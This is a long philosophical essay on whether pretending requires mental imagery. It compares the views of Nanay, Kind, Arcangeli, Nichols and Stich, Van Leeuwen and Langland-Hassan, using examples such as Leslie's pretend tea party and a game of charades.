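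In his response, Nanay suggests that the two accounts may be compatible. Writing on the day before the 2024 American presidential election, he found it painful to imagine the Republican candidate winning but not that bad to suppose it. He thinks this is because he elaborates the thought with emotionally laden imagery when he imagines it. He also accepts that supposing involves the commitment Arcangeli describes, so both accounts could be true of his thoughts about the election. But he and Arcangeli still disagree about imagining in general, since she thinks that some of it could happen without imagery and he thinks that none of it does.

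The election is also a strange example for him to rely on, because it is a report of how things felt to him, and he warns elsewhere that introspection is a poor guide to imagery because people differ so much. He also accepts in his book that visualising an apple may have no emotional charge, in which case emotion can't be what makes something imagining.

### Could imagery replace imagination?

In *Against imagination*, Nanay compares "imagination" to "lily", a word that works well enough in conversation but doesn't pick out a scientifically respectable group of plants. Biologists get more use out of the genus *Erythronium*, and Nanay thinks mental imagery is the scientific replacement for imagination. His reason is that imagery can explain everything that imagination is used to explain. He doesn't object to imagination being varied, since mammals are varied too and biologists still find "mammal"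 useful. He describes sensory imagining as the voluntary and conscious use of imagery, and cognitive imagining as supposing with imagery added. He also argues that people share imagery with other animals, so a theory of the human mind should start with imagery and come to language later. Ryle's view was nearly the opposite, since he kept imagination and wanted to get rid of the images.

Kind's *Why We Need Imagination* appeared in the same collection, but it is only partly a reply. Kind mentions the idea of reducing imagination to imagery, then answers four other challenges, and refers to Nanay only in her notes. In one note she agrees that philosophers shouldn't put too much weight on ordinary language. Her defence of imagination depends on the skill and resistance that, in her view, set imagining apart from supposing, not on the everyday word.

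One of Kind's objections to Langland-Hassan works at least as well against Nanay. Chris, who is having a midlife crisis, scrolls through the Tesla website and pictures driving a Model X, without judging that the car would help or necessarily wanting it. Kind complains that Langland-Hassan's category is so broad that it hides what is distinctive about this state. Nanay's category is even broader, since it also includes dreams and imagery of the hidden parts of cats. He narrows it for sensory imagining by requiring the imagery to be conscious and voluntary. But someone who deliberately calls up her dead grandmother's face, as it looked on a particular afternoon, meets both requirements even though she is remembering. To exclude her, Nanay would have to specify how she takes the image, which would bring an attitude back into his account.

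Nanay's account of big decisions has the same difficulty. After college, he had to choose between graduate programmes in Britain and the United States. He imagined himself in a gown at college dinners, and then in flip-flops in Californian diners. Imagery partly explains such choices, because people choosing between two attractive prospects tend to pick the one they imagine more vividly. But a vivid memory of a diner would not have influenced his decision in the same way as imagining himself in one in the future, and he needs more than the concept of imagery to explain why.

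The format of imagery may also be part of the explanation. In *The nature of mental imagery*, a critical notice of Nanay's book, Shepherd cites Myers's argument that people can learn things by imagining because imagery has an analog format, in which differences in the representation correspond to differences in what it represents, as on a map. If Myers is right, we need to know how an image represents as well as what triggered it.

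To justify replacing imagination with imagery, Nanay would have to show that imagery does something in cognitive imagining, not just that it is present. Experimenters could test this by using the yellow light to disrupt people's early visual areas while they imagine that something is so and, separately, while they suppose it. If the imagining became less detailed or less moving and the supposing stayed the same, that would support him. If nothing changed, his claim would look less plausible, though he could still appeal to imagery in the other senses.

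Kind would have to show that skill at imagining is more than skill at forming images. If she found people who got better at imagining how a neighbour would take bad news without getting better at visualising, that would help her defend imagination against Nanay, but it would not support her older claim that every imagining needs an image. Arcangeli needs a sign that distinguishes supposing from imagining when both involve the same proposition and the same imagery.

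So far, Nanay has made a good case that imagery can occur without imagining, but a much weaker one that imagining always involves imagery. Even if he is right about both, premise B would be true only in a sense that allows someone to imagine, and perhaps to pretend, without having any image she could report.

The three philosophers would classify some simple cases as follows. Kind and Arcangeli don't discuss a tune stuck in the head, so their entries for it are inferred from their general views.

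| Case | Kind | Arcangeli | Nanay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tune stuck in the head | Imagery; probably not imagining, unless the person does something with it (inferred) | Imagery; imagining only if the person takes a perception-like imaginative attitude (inferred) | Imagery, not imagining |
| Deliberately visualising a face | Sensory imagining, unless the person is simply remembering the face | Perception-like imagining, with imagery as its content | Sensory imagining: the voluntary use of conscious imagery |
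| Supposing that a number is prime | Not imagining | A type of imagining in its own right; needs no imagery | Not imagining; imagery may accompany it but is no part of it |

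## What do theories with a separate imaginative attitude say imagery does in pretending?

Many philosophers and psychologists explain pretending by an attitude of imagining that is distinct from both belief and desire. On these sui generis theories, imagining is a basic attitude, not one made out of beliefs, desires or intentions. People who hold these theories usually accept premise A, that pretending requires imagining. Whether they must also accept that pretending requires imagery depends on what role, if any, images play in their explanation.

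A good test case for these theories is a pretend tea party that Leslie (1994), in *Pretending and believing*, used to study how two-year-olds reason about things that aren't really happening. An experimenter told ten children, aged 26 to 36 months (average 32.6), that it was a toy seal's birthday, and each child pretended to fill two toy cups from a bottle. The experimenter said "Watch this!", turned one cup upside down, shook it and put it back beside the other. He then asked the child to point to the full cup and the empty cup. Both cups had been empty the whole time, but all ten children pointed to the one he had turned over as the empty one. The chance of this happening if they were all guessing is about one in a thousand.

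The party included other tests. Sammy Seal emptied a cup over Porky Pig's head, and when the experimenter asked what had happened, one child wiped the pig with a tissue and another refilled the cup. Larry Lamb had a bath in a hollow between four toy bricks. The experimenter dipped a cup into the hollow and asked what was in it, and nine of the ten children gave a suitable answer, such as "water". Nine children then had to dress Larry again, and all of them reached for or pointed to the bare patch of table where the experimenter had put the imaginary clothes.

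To pretend that an empty cup contains tea, a child has to treat it as full while knowing that it is empty. Leslie thinks she "decouples" the thought that it contains tea from her thoughts about the real cup, much as quotation marks separate what someone else said from what the speaker is saying. She can therefore pretend that an empty cup is full without contradicting herself, but not that it is both full and empty. He also thinks that she uses the concept of pretending, though Friedman and Leslie (2007) add that she needn't have the general concept of a mental state or consciously reflect on what pretending is. Philosophers and psychologists have argued a good deal about the concept of pretending, but decoupling could work the same way whether or not the child has that concept, and whether or not she pictures any tea.

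### The tea party, step by step

Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive Theory of Pretense*, describe in more detail how a child might get from the start of the game to pointing at a cup. They begin with the common view that people act on beliefs and desires, and draw each kind of state as a box. A box groups states that work alike and does not stand for a place in the brain. They add a third box, the Possible World Box, which holds representations of what the world would be like if some assumption were true. The person may neither believe the assumption nor want it to be true.

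When the tea party begins, the child puts a premise into this box, such as "We are going to have a tea party." Very little follows from that alone, so she also needs much of what she already believes, such as that cups hold liquid and that it spills out when someone turns a cup over. But if she added all her beliefs, she would get contradictions, because she believes that the cups are empty, and in the game they have tea in them.

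Nichols and Stich solve this problem with a mechanism they call the UpDater, which they think people need anyway. Suppose a father believes that his baby is asleep with her teddy bear beside her, and then hears the bear hit the floor and the baby giggle. He changes a few beliefs and leaves the rest alone. Nichols and Stich admit that nobody knows in detail how people do this, but people do it all the time. In the tea party, the pretend premise takes the place of the new information. The UpDater leaves the belief that the cups are empty out of the Possible World Box and includes the belief about upturned cups.

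The experimenter then turns over a green cup. The child sees him do it, and the same mechanism that draws inferences from her beliefs infers that the cup is empty. The conclusion happens to be true, which is odd for something she is pretending. Leslie thinks such cases are common, and mentions two sisters, described by the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, whose favourite game was pretending to be sisters.

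A Script Elaborator fills in details that the pretender can't infer, such as whether the bottle holds juice or tea, which the premise leaves open. Nichols and Stich recorded ten college students acting out various scenes, and the recordings show why a theory needs both inference and elaboration. In a fast food restaurant, a cashier took $20 for an order of $4.85 and gave $15.15 in change, an amount the pretender could work out by arithmetic. In a fancier restaurant, a diner asked for a sharper knife, and the waiter brought him a two-handed Japanese sword and then accidentally beheaded the diner's companion with it. The pretenders couldn't have inferred that from the usual restaurant routine.

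So far the child has only imagined a tea party, and the two philosophers say this gives them a theory of imagination but not one of pretending. To explain why she points, they add a conditional belief and a desire. She believes that if there had been tea in the cups, the green one would now be empty, and she wants to behave roughly as she would if the tea party were real. This desire is an ordinary one, not a pretend one, and other ordinary desires can limit it. One student pretending to hear a burglar in the basement picked up a real phone and dialled 911, but took care that the call didn't go through.

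### Could the child do all this without images?

Nothing in these steps requires the child to form an image. Nichols and Stich suggest that pretend representations are in the same "code" as beliefs, and use this to explain why one inference mechanism can work on both. Many people who share their general view of belief think the code consists of sentences. Nichols and Stich don't claim this, and say they would accept it if some representations turned out not to be sentence-like.

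The model is therefore compatible with mental imagery. A child might work out what happened to the tea by picturing it splashing onto the table, provided that people can also use mental images to work out what to believe. But she could equally rely on the general belief that upturned cups spill their contents. We can't tell from Leslie's results which she does, because she would point to the green cup either way.

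On this model, her thought about the tea counts as imagining because of how it interacts with her other states. It leads to further thoughts about the party, but it doesn't make her believe that the table is wet. These interactions are facts about her attitude and don't show what format the representation has. Someone could hold both a sui generis theory and the view that all imagining needs images, as Kind might given her imagery model, but they would need a separate argument for the images.

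Kind might answer that a child who gets by without images is only supposing that there is tea. This is a fair worry, because Nichols and Stich think people use the Possible World Box for hypothetical reasoning as well as for play. But their model can distinguish imagining from supposing without appealing to images. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Jonathan Weinberg and Aaron Meskin argued in 2006 that the two typically engage different mechanisms. On their account, the updating mechanism typically works on what people imagine but not on what they merely suppose, and the elaborator plays little part in supposing. By this standard, a child who keeps track of the cups, chooses the drink and wipes down the pig is doing more than supposing, whether or not she pictures anything.

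### Images that guide the body

Van Leeuwen (2011), in *Imagination Is Where the Action Is*, thinks that mental imagery can explain the specific movements people make when they pretend, and that theories like Nichols and Stich's can't. For example, someone pretending to drink from a cup that isn't there has to move their hand to a particular place and close their fingers to a certain width.

In *Imagination and Action*, Van Leeuwen starts from how people handle real things. He points out that someone reaching for a cup doesn't form one belief that it is eight inches from her hand and then another that it is seven inches away. Her sight of the cup guides her hand. He argues that an image can do the same job when there is no cup to see, because imagery shares the format of perception and the brain processes the two in much the same areas.

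For this to work, the image has to fit with what the person sees. Van Leeuwen invites his readers to look at an empty chair and imagine Santa Claus sitting in it. Santa seems to be in the same space as the chair, with his boots at some definite distance from its legs. A child in a pretend sword fight can visualise a sword in her friend's empty hand and duck as it comes towards her head. Here the image gives her an object to act on. An image can also give a pretender something to copy. A player who draws the card "flying bird" in charades pictures a bird and flaps his arms as it does, and he may chirp too if he imagines the bird chirping.

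The last part of the account is a forward model, which is the brain's prediction of how a motor command will move the body. Van Leeuwen thinks a person can construct one in imagination without committing to the movement, as a basketball player does when she mentally rehearses a free throw before taking it. He illustrates the whole account with a skunk he met while jogging. He visualised it spraying, imagined a path across the street that would take him out of range, and then took that path. He thinks almost the same representations would have guided him if he had only been pretending that there was a skunk. The main differences are that he would have believed the skunk to be imaginary and would not have expected to trip over it.

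On this view, imagining guides the pretender's movements directly, whereas for Nichols and Stich it does so only through conditional beliefs. Van Leeuwen finds those beliefs implausible. He once saw two comic actors who were acting out a duel suddenly pretend to mount pterodactyls and joust. Neither believed that he would mount a pterodactyl if he were in a duel. Similarly, someone playing a doctor can choose whether to perform an operation or refuse, but people can't choose what to believe.

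These objections are less damaging than they look because the actor can change the premise as he goes along. Once he decides that the duel is fought on pterodactyls, he only has to believe that someone in that duel would be riding one. The doctor's choice works the same way.

A harder case for conditional beliefs is a man who pretends to be a child who is pretending to be a dinosaur. Van Leeuwen says he can't make sense of the belief "if I were a child, then if I were a dinosaur, I would hunt." But the man could believe that a child pretending to be a dinosaur would stamp and roar. That belief uses the concept of pretending, which Nichols and Stich accept that adults have, though they deny that toddlers need it in order to pretend. Even if all three objections succeeded, they would show only that conditional beliefs don't produce pretending, and it would take more evidence to show that images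 do.

That evidence is limited. Van Leeuwen points out that players of Simon Says often copy the leader when they don't want to and know they shouldn't, which suggests that seeing a movement can lead someone to make it without help from belief or desire. This is good evidence about perception, but it doesn't show that mental images have the same effect. In the 2011 paper, Van Leeuwen writes that, as far as he knows, nobody had rigorously tested whether pretenders' images combine with what they see, or whether people shape their movements by copying an image. Brain imaging is not much help, since active pretending, such as a pretend sword fight, is hard to do in a scanner.

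Van Leeuwen's claim is mainly about causes, which is the second of the four senses of "requires" set out at the start. He thinks that imagery is the most immediate cause of pretend movements in human beings, which leaves open how a different kind of mind might produce them. He goes further when he discusses a case in which you use your hands to show a friend the size of an animal whose name you don't know. He argues that if you are visualising a groundhog, you are gesturing the size of a groundhog, and that if you were visualising a porcupine, you would be doing something else, even if your hands moved in exactly the same way. The image would then be part of what makes your gesture the action it is. One could reply that the difference lies in which animal you saw. Even if he is right, it follows only that images are part of *some* actions, and he doesn't say that they are part of every act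 of pretending.

The imagery also does not have to be visual. His examples include sounds, the feel of a massage technique and the player's sense of her own free throw, and he says that some of the imagery can be unconscious. He also describes a guest at a grand lunch who imagines that he is an actor in a Gilbert and Sullivan musical. The guest thinks of himself differently but has no "additional visualizations", because the room already contains everything he needs.

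### A waiter with a real pad

The lunch guest example suggests a test for Van Leeuwen's account. If the surroundings can provide what an image otherwise would, a pretender with good props and a good knowledge of the real activity might need no images. Some of the students in the restaurant scenes came close to this, writing the diner's order on a real pad. Others wiggled one hand in the air and held the other as though it were gripping a pad.

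The student with the pad can see and feel what she is writing on, so she needs no image to guide her pencil. She also knows that waiters offer drinks, come back after a few minutes and take the order, and she could know this without being able to picture any particular waiter. She is still pretending, since she knows that there is no restaurant and that nobody will get any pasta.

Van Leeuwen's own account of props fits her well. He says that a child playing spaceships on a sofa uses two "maps" at once, one of her beliefs about the sofa, such as how long it is, and one of her imaginings about the ship, such as that the control room is at the far end. Both guide her steps. In support, he cites an experiment by Claire Golomb and Regina Kuersten in which children made playdough "cookies" with an adult, who then took a real bite out of one. The children were typically surprised, so they must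 have remembered that it was playdough. He describes the maps as consisting of beliefs and propositional imaginings. Images may be part of either, but he notes that many scholars think propositional imagining doesn't require them.

Van Leeuwen could say that the student is copying an image of a waiter, as the charades player copies a bird. Perhaps she is the first time, but someone who has waited tables for years doesn't have to picture a waiter to act like one. Van Leeuwen partly concedes this in discussing what he calls semi-pretence, such as two friends at a pool holding up their fingers to score the dives, without quite playing at being judges. He allows that such behaviour can become a habit and continue after the image behind it has gone, but he suggests that there may then be no sense in calling it pretence. That seems wrong for full pretence at least. An actor who has played a waiter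 two hundred times may do it entirely from habit, but he is still pretending to be a waiter.

*What guides pretence? (2016)* takes this line of thought much further, proposing that pretenders get their guidance from the possibilities for action around them and from the people they play with, rather than from any mental representations. This is plausible for a toddler whose mother hands her a banana and says it's Daddy on the phone. It is less plausible for a child on her own, because she could eat the banana at least as readily as pretend to make a call with it, and something has to explain why she chooses the call. Even if the pad does guide the student's hand, she could still be imagining being a waiter.

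The student without a pad is a better case for Van Leeuwen. She has to keep one hand where the pad would be and write on it with the other, and nothing in the room marks the place. She may be relying on an image of a pad, or on a practised movement that her hands can carry out with or without one. Van Leeuwen would probably describe the practised movement as imagining too, because it involves a forward model. But people also use forward models when they write on real pads. If a forward model is enough for imagery, nearly everything people do with their bodies involves imagery, and imagery does not distinguish pretending from other actions. If he means only the forward models that people construct in imagination, as the basketball player does, an experienced waiter probably does not construct one.

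His account is most convincing when the absent thing is unfamiliar or moving. To stroke an imaginary cat as it walks along the back of a sofa, a person has to keep track of where the cat is. Leslie's children had an easier task with Larry's clothes, since they had watched the experimenter put them down and only had to remember the spot. The cat doesn't stay in one spot, so it is hard to see how anyone could stroke it convincingly without representing its position somehow. This would be spatial imagery, the representation of absent layout, position and movement. It needn't include the cat's colour or any other detail of how it looks.

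Researchers could learn more by asking people to mime drinking, with and without a cup, while holding a coloured pattern in mind. If the pattern made them clumsier only when they had no cup, that would suggest that visual images were guiding their hands. If tapping out a rhythm with the other hand disrupted them instead, a motor explanation would be more plausible.

### Rehearsing an action

The philosopher Peter Carruthers argues in *Human creativity* that children at play and adults solving problems share the basic abilities to come up with suppositions and reason with them. He thinks pretending evolved because it gives children practice in adult creativity. On this view, a girl who runs a pretend café would be practising abilities she will later need to find unusual solutions to real problems.

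Carruthers's claim about learning is that children pretend in order to get better at something else, not that they need imagery to learn to pretend. The abilities he mentions don't obviously involve imagery either, since even Nanay, who finds imagery almost everywhere, thinks supposing doesn't involve it.

Imagery plays a larger role if the rehearsal happens in the child's head, an idea also associated with Carruthers. She might imagine lifting the banana to her ear, like the prospect, and so do it. This would help explain why anyone wants to pretend, which Nichols and Stich leave unexplained, though they suspect that the answer lies in evolution. Mental rehearsal would make imagery a cause of the pretending, as it is for Van Leeuwen, but the imagery could be entirely non-visual, such as an image of how it feels to raise an arm and speak. Mental rehearsal also can't explain all pretending,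 because many children grab the banana as soon as someone offers it and say hello, apparently without rehearsing anything.

### Two kinds of imagining, one of them idle

Currie and Ravenscroft think that people can recreate perceptions as well as beliefs. But Van Leeuwen observes that, although they discuss mental imagery and imagined movement in their book, they don't use either to explain how people produce pretend actions. On his reading of them, a girl says a magic spell because she has a belief-like imagining that it will carry her to a magic kingdom and a desire-like imagining to go there. She may also see the kingdom in her mind's eye, but that isn't what makes her say the spell.

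The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy instead presents Currie and Ravenscroft's theory as one in which pretending doesn't require imagination, and includes them among the philosophers who deny that imagining leads directly to action. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, though Van Leeuwen mentions in a note that Currie and Ravenscroft consider four ways people could be motivated to pretend, which may matter here. The girl doesn't need an image on either description. Their theory supports at most the weakest sense of "requires", in which imagery enriches pretending, and that imagery could be visual, auditory or of any other sensory kind.

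Van Leeuwen's main example against imaginative desires also illustrates how imagery could enrich a game of pretend. He finds Limburger cheese so repulsive that merely imagining eating it might disgust him, yet he can pretend to eat a plateful. If imaginative desires explain both what people pretend and what they feel about it, he seems to need one to eat the cheese and another never to touch it, and it is unclear why the first should control his actions and the second his feelings. He would explain the disgust by imagery, which he thinks stirs emotions along the same pathways as perception. That is plausible, and imagining the smell would no doubt improve his performance. But someone who could neither smell nor imagine smells could still pretend to eat the cheese by lifting an empty fork, chewing and grimacing.

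## What is left for imagery if pretending is only belief, desire and intention?

Nichols and Stich disagree with Van Leeuwen about what guides a pretender's actions, but all three posit a state of imagining that is neither a belief nor a desire. In *Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan (2020) argues that people imagine things without any such state. He wants to explain imagining in terms of other states, following the philosopher Fred Dretske's rule that a recipe for a cake can't list a cake among its ingredients. He uses beliefs, desires, intentions and similar states, which we need anyway to explain ordinary actions, such as why a man watching football gets up to fetch a beer.

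In his *Summary of Explaining Imagination*, Langland-Hassan says that he took the activities philosophers explain by imagination, tried to explain each one without it, and never found anything missing. He concluded that imagining consists of the states he had used in its place, not that nobody imagines anything. This matters for premise A, that pretending requires imagining. In 2012 he had argued that we can explain pretending without imagination, which suggests that premise A is false. In the book pretenders do imagine, so he can accept the premise, but only because he has changed what it commits him to.

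### Two meanings of "imagine"

Langland-Hassan thinks "imagine" is ambiguous, much as "bat" is. To I-imagine is to use mental imagery in thought, for whatever purpose. To A-imagine is to engage in "rich, elaborated, epistemically safe thought" about what is unreal or merely possible. "Epistemically safe" means that a person isn't being unreasonable when she thinks in this way about something she doesn't believe. This excludes delusions, which can be just as elaborate. The A stands for "attitude", but he leaves that word out of the definition because he doesn't want to assume that there is a special attitude before he has looked for one.

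One episode can be both I-imagining and A-imagining. In an example of Walton's, a shoe salesman named Fred pictures a mansion and fancy cars while he daydreams about being rich. He is using images, and he is thinking at length about something unreal. But someone who uses an image to remember this morning's Cheerios is only I-imagining. And if a lawyer asks a judge to imagine the absurd lawsuits that would follow from a ruling, the judge may A-imagine them without picturing anything.

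Langland-Hassan agrees with Nanay that imagery can be unconscious, but he worries that Nanay's definition covers too much. He defines imagery as the kind or kinds of state that no outside stimulus causes and that people typically describe as image-like or sensory when they notice them. Visual processing that people rarely or never described that way would not be imagery. He also limits I-imagining to thought, so someone who sees a cat through a picket fence is not I-imagining its hidden parts, even if Nanay is right that the viewer's visual system supplies them.

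These definitions clarify the earlier worry that the two premises are about different kinds of imagining. If both are about I-imagining, premise A is just what the argument was meant to prove. If both are about A-imagining, premise B is false as long as someone can A-imagine without an image.

Langland-Hassan thinks that children can pretend without mental imagery. For example, Jamie pretends to set out plates for a tea party while Sophia pretends to fold napkins. They might picture a tea party and copy it, but they might instead rely on what they know about tea parties, which they could tell us if we asked, apparently without picturing anything. In reply to the objection that they need images, he points out that people also use imagery to decide how to climb a wall or decorate a room, so using it doesn't turn an action into pretending. He sees no reason why pretending should need imagery,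 unless all thought and action does.

This doesn't prove that pretending can happen without imagery. Imagery could be necessary for pretending, as eyesight is for watching charades, even if it isn't special to pretending. But his opponent must now show that pretending needs imagery in a way that other activities don't. If Nanay is right that language always brings imagery with it, Sophia may need imagery to pretend, but only in the way she needs it to ask for more juice.

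Kind could say that Jamie and Sophia are merely supposing that there is a tea party. Langland-Hassan counts supposing as a less elaborate sort of A-imagining, and he doubts that contradictions or feelings show that the two differ in kind. He says he wouldn't know what to do if someone asked him to suppose that all squares have fifty-two sides. When philosophers say that they can suppose something terrible and feel nothing, he asks how they know that they weren't also imagining it. If they know because they noticed no image, they have assumed that imagining needs images. This argument works well against anyone who relies on introspection, but less well against Kind's claim that imagining is a skill and supposing isn't, since other people can observe a skill.

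### Images inside beliefs and decisions

Many people picture things when they pretend. If a mental image could only belong to a special imaginative state, those people would be in that state, and the account of pretending as only belief, desire and intention would fail. So Langland-Hassan has to show that an image can be part of a belief, a desire or a decision.

Memory is his clearest case. Suppose he tries to recall the hairdo of Mrs. Wells, who taught him English in twelfth grade. The image is of her because he decided to picture her hair, but he can't decide what her hair was like. If he pictures curls and her hair was straight, he has misremembered, just as he would have if he had said it was curly. A participant in a mental rotation experiment also makes a judgment, which may be wrong, when she works out how some blocks would look from behind by picturing them turning.

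In an earlier paper, *Imaginative Attitudes*, Langland-Hassan criticises the view that an image always represents its object as present. On that view, someone who pictures a flying cow harmlessly misrepresents her surroundings. He objects that this kind of misrepresentation has nothing to do with what people use images for. An architect's image may solve a design problem or lead her into a dangerous miscalculation, whether or not the building is in front of her. He would rather assess an image by the attitude it belongs to, so an image in a judgment about the past is accurate if things were as the image represents them.

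An image of an arch doesn't show which arch it is, though, so it can't be a whole judgment. Van Leeuwen explains the solution in *Pennywise Parsimony*, a critical essay on the book, using Langland-Hassan's example of the Arc de Triomphe painted silver. A person judges that the painted monument would be like *this*, where "this" stands for an image of a big silver arch. The part without an image specifies what the judgment is about, and the image shows how it would look. Gregory's example of the cat with owners in Paris has a similar structure, except that the part added to the image there was a supposition and here it belongs to a judgment.

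Van Leeuwen rejects the theory as a whole but welcomes this part of it. He points out that people want a grilled cheese sandwich with the cheese stretching in a certain way, and that they decide to make a vase of a certain oblong shape. He thinks philosophers have often missed such states because they assume that a belief can't contain an image.

### A bodybuilder at charades

*Explaining Imagination* opens with a reader who wakes up without an imagination and lets down her partners at charades. How could she pretend to be a bodybuilder if she can't imagine being one? Langland-Hassan answers that to pretend that some X is a Y, a person needs only some knowledge of Ys' usual features and "a desire to make X saliently Y-like". In his example of a man using a banana as a telephone, we say the man is only pretending because he doesn't believe the banana is a telephone.

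Suppose that a player called Ana draws the card "bodybuilder". On this recipe, her state of mind might be as follows.

- **Desires:** She wants her team to guess the word, and for that reason she wants to make herself saliently like a bodybuilder.
- **Beliefs she already has:** Bodybuilders have enormous muscles, lift weights and pose on a stage with their arms bent. The rules don't let her speak. She is not a bodybuilder, and flexing won't make her one.
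- **New judgments:** If she mimes lifting a barbell, her team may guess "weightlifter". Bending both arms and turning slowly from side to side would look more like a bodybuilder.
- **Intention:** She will hold that pose until somebody gets it.

The states listed for Ana don't include the thought "I am a bodybuilder". According to Langland-Hassan, she is nevertheless imagining that she is a bodybuilder, because in this setting having those states amounts to imagining it. He compares this to suspicion. Suspecting that it will rain may be nothing more than believing that rain is fairly likely, even though the suspicion and the belief have different contents. He also denies that every case of imagining is made up of the same kinds of states. Fred's daydream, for example, consists mostly of desires.

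Langland-Hassan uses these two points to answer the standard reasons for thinking that imagining can't be a matter of belief. Shannon Spaulding observes, for instance, that imagining that a mud pie is delicious doesn't lead anyone to eat it, and that people can imagine at will but can't believe at will. Langland-Hassan replies with the example of Uncle Joe, who holds a mud pie to his face and says "Mmm, tasty!" to amuse his nephew. Joe acts on a belief about how to treat the mud like a chocolate pie, so he doesn't swallow it. He can't choose what to believe about pies, but he could have chosen to think about something else. He could have pretended to be a catfish, for example, drawing on his beliefs that catfish have whiskers and bark when they are out of water.

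Ana doesn't need an image for anything on her list, since she could have read how bodybuilders stand. But an image could be part of almost everything on it. She might judge that the pose looks like *this* and decide to hold her arms like *that*. The image would then guide her much as one guides Van Leeuwen's charades player, who flaps his arms like the bird he pictures. If she mistakenly pictured a ballet dancer's arms, her judgment would be false and her team would guess wrong. Langland-Hassan can accept all of this. He denies that Ana must take the special attitude towards being a bodybuilder that other philosophers thought she needed, but he doesn't deny that she can use images.

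So imagery is optional on this theory, but it can still matter. If Ana decides to hold her arms like *that*, the image is part of her decision. Without it she would have to make a different decision, perhaps one she could put into words. If the card said "your boss", she might not find the words, because she would need to know how her boss walks in more detail than most people can describe. She might rely on an image, or on a feeling for the movement that came from copying him before. Either would fit the recipe, which requires that she know what he is like but not that she know it in a particular way.

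The recipe alone counts some people as pretending who aren't. A woman who makes vegan cheese knows what cheese is like, wants to make her product saliently cheese-like and doesn't believe that it is cheese, but she isn't pretending. She isn't playing a game, whereas the man with the banana wants to play one and Uncle Joe believes that he is playing one. The game must be a *pretence* game, which is what Joe believes he is playing. If every pretender needs such a belief, then a toddler who pretends must have the concept of pretending, as Leslie thinks and as Nichols and Stich deny. Adding the game to the recipe would not make imagery necessary.

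Some pretences take more working out. Few people have beliefs about what generally happens when an aeroplane engine lands in a back garden, so Langland-Hassan says that someone pretending this has happened might first have to judge what would follow. Many philosophers think that people make such judgments by imagining the event and seeing what follows. Langland-Hassan thinks that general beliefs can be enough. Someone who believes that liquid spills from a container when it falls over can infer that if her cup falls over, the coffee will spill, without ever representing the cup as having fallen. The children at Leslie's tea party could have worked out which cup to call empty in this way. Nichols and Stich also think that a conditional belief guides the child's behaviour, so the remaining dispute is whether she needs a separate box to arrive at that belief.

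### Why his two kinds are not Arcangeli's

Arcangeli distinguishes sensory imagination, which recreates perceiving, from cognitive imagination, which recreates believing. Langland-Hassan thinks A-imagining is roughly what others mean by cognitive or belief-like imagining, but that I-imagining is broader than Arcangeli's sensory imagination. It includes remembering the Cheerios and turning the blocks. He argues that the image in such a case is the person's judgment about breakfast or the blocks, not a stand-in for a perception. Sharing a format with perception isn't enough to make the image a recreation of it, since on most views beliefs and desires also share a format, and nobody thinks that desires recreate beliefs.

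He also denies that his two kinds of imagining belong to one family, whereas hers do. When philosophers say that a belief-like imagining recreates a belief, they mean that it does some of what a belief does. When they say that an image recreates a perception, he thinks they mean only that it has the same format. If so, using "recreate" for both hides how little the two kinds have in common.

Arcangeli, in *Imagination Between Bats and Cats*, agrees that the two pairs don't match but thinks he has misplaced her sensory kind. She treats imagery as content and imagining as an attitude, so she puts sensory imagination with the attitudes. In her view, it shares perception's format and also copies part of what perceiving does and what perceiving is like. She would therefore widen A-imagining to include sensory and cognitive imagination, as well as supposing. Imagination would then be one kind with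 several varieties, like cats.

In his reply on the same page, Langland-Hassan asks what a person recreates when she remembers a friend's birthday party. Her memory resembles a past perception in some respects and a belief in others, and he sees no principled way to decide which of the two it recreates. He adds that if an imagining resembles a belief, the belief also resembles the imagining, so Arcangeli needs some further feature that all imaginings have and beliefs lack. Arcangeli answers that what seems to be one state may be several imaginings mixed together. She admits that she has only begun to develop a satisfying account of the further feature.

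Ana's images suggest that each of them is right about some cases. If she pictures a pose to find out how bodybuilders stand, and would correct the picture if she saw a photograph, the image works as part of a judgment. But she might also picture herself oiled under stage lights while the crowd roars, and no photograph would make her correct that. Langland-Hassan could call this second image a desire, as he does with Fred's mansion, but Ana may have no wish to be on that stage. Arcangeli's description fits this image better, although Ana doesn't need it to win the round.

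Arcangeli objects to the reduction itself because chemists explain water by something at a lower level, whereas imagining, believing and desiring are all on the level of everyday psychology. This objection isn't very damaging, because suspicion and belief are on the same level too, and explaining one by the other still seems informative. She also complains that he describes pretenders from the outside and leaves out what imagining is like for the person doing it.

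Langland-Hassan holds that people can tell by introspection whether they have an image, but not whether their state is an imagining and nothing else. We also don't usually expect beliefs and desires to show up in consciousness. A man fetching a beer needn't tell himself there is some in the fridge. This helps explain Kind's example of children so absorbed in being cats that they no longer ask themselves what a cat would do. Their beliefs about cats can go on guiding them while their minds are on the game. It does less to explain why being absorbed feels so different from following instructions for acting like a cat.

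### Is a special attitude worth its price?

Van Leeuwen thinks that leaving out a separate attitude of imagining makes the theory only slightly simpler and leaves a good deal unexplained. A mind that has beliefs can already represent things, draw inferences and use the results to guide its actions. To imagine, it only has to use the same abilities in a restricted way, for example by acting on a representation only within a game.

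In his *Replies to Hill, Kim, Tuna, and Van Leeuwen*, Langland-Hassan says that economy was never the main attraction of his view. He wants to explain imagination, which he thinks his opponents leave unexplained. The attitude they posit sometimes guides action and sometimes doesn't, and it sometimes follows the facts and sometimes ignores them, so we can predict little about what someone will do from knowing that she has it. He has a point. If Ana believes that bodybuilders flex and wants to look like one, we can expect her to flex, whereas someone who merely imagines being a bodybuilder may sit still. But Nichols and Stich can predict the flexing too, because they add to the imagining a desire to behave as if the pretence were true.

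Van Leeuwen thinks the theory can't explain why he is never mistaken when he imagines something, such as a unicorn in his garden. If his imagining were really a belief that a unicorn could be there, he would be mistaken if unicorns turned out to be impossible. Langland-Hassan accepts this consequence and insists only that nobody makes a mistake merely by imagining what she knows to be false. In charades, that seems to be the only protection from error anyone has, since a player who thinks that bodybuilders wear tutus is mistaken, and her mistake will hurt her team.

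Free play is harder for Langland-Hassan to explain. A girl who knows that catfish don't sing may still pretend to be a singing catfish, and her beliefs about catfish don't explain the singing. He discusses a similar case, in which readers add their own details to a story. He says they are deciding how to experience the story, and that such a decision can contain an image. The girl could likewise decide that her catfish sings. Van Leeuwen objects that the images often come without any decision to have them. Langland-Hassan replies that the image is part of the decision, and that people don't usually decide to make their decisions. This reply is consistent, but it doesn't explain where the singing came from. He criticizes Nichols and Stich's Script Elaborator as a black box, but a decision that simply happens seems no more transparent.

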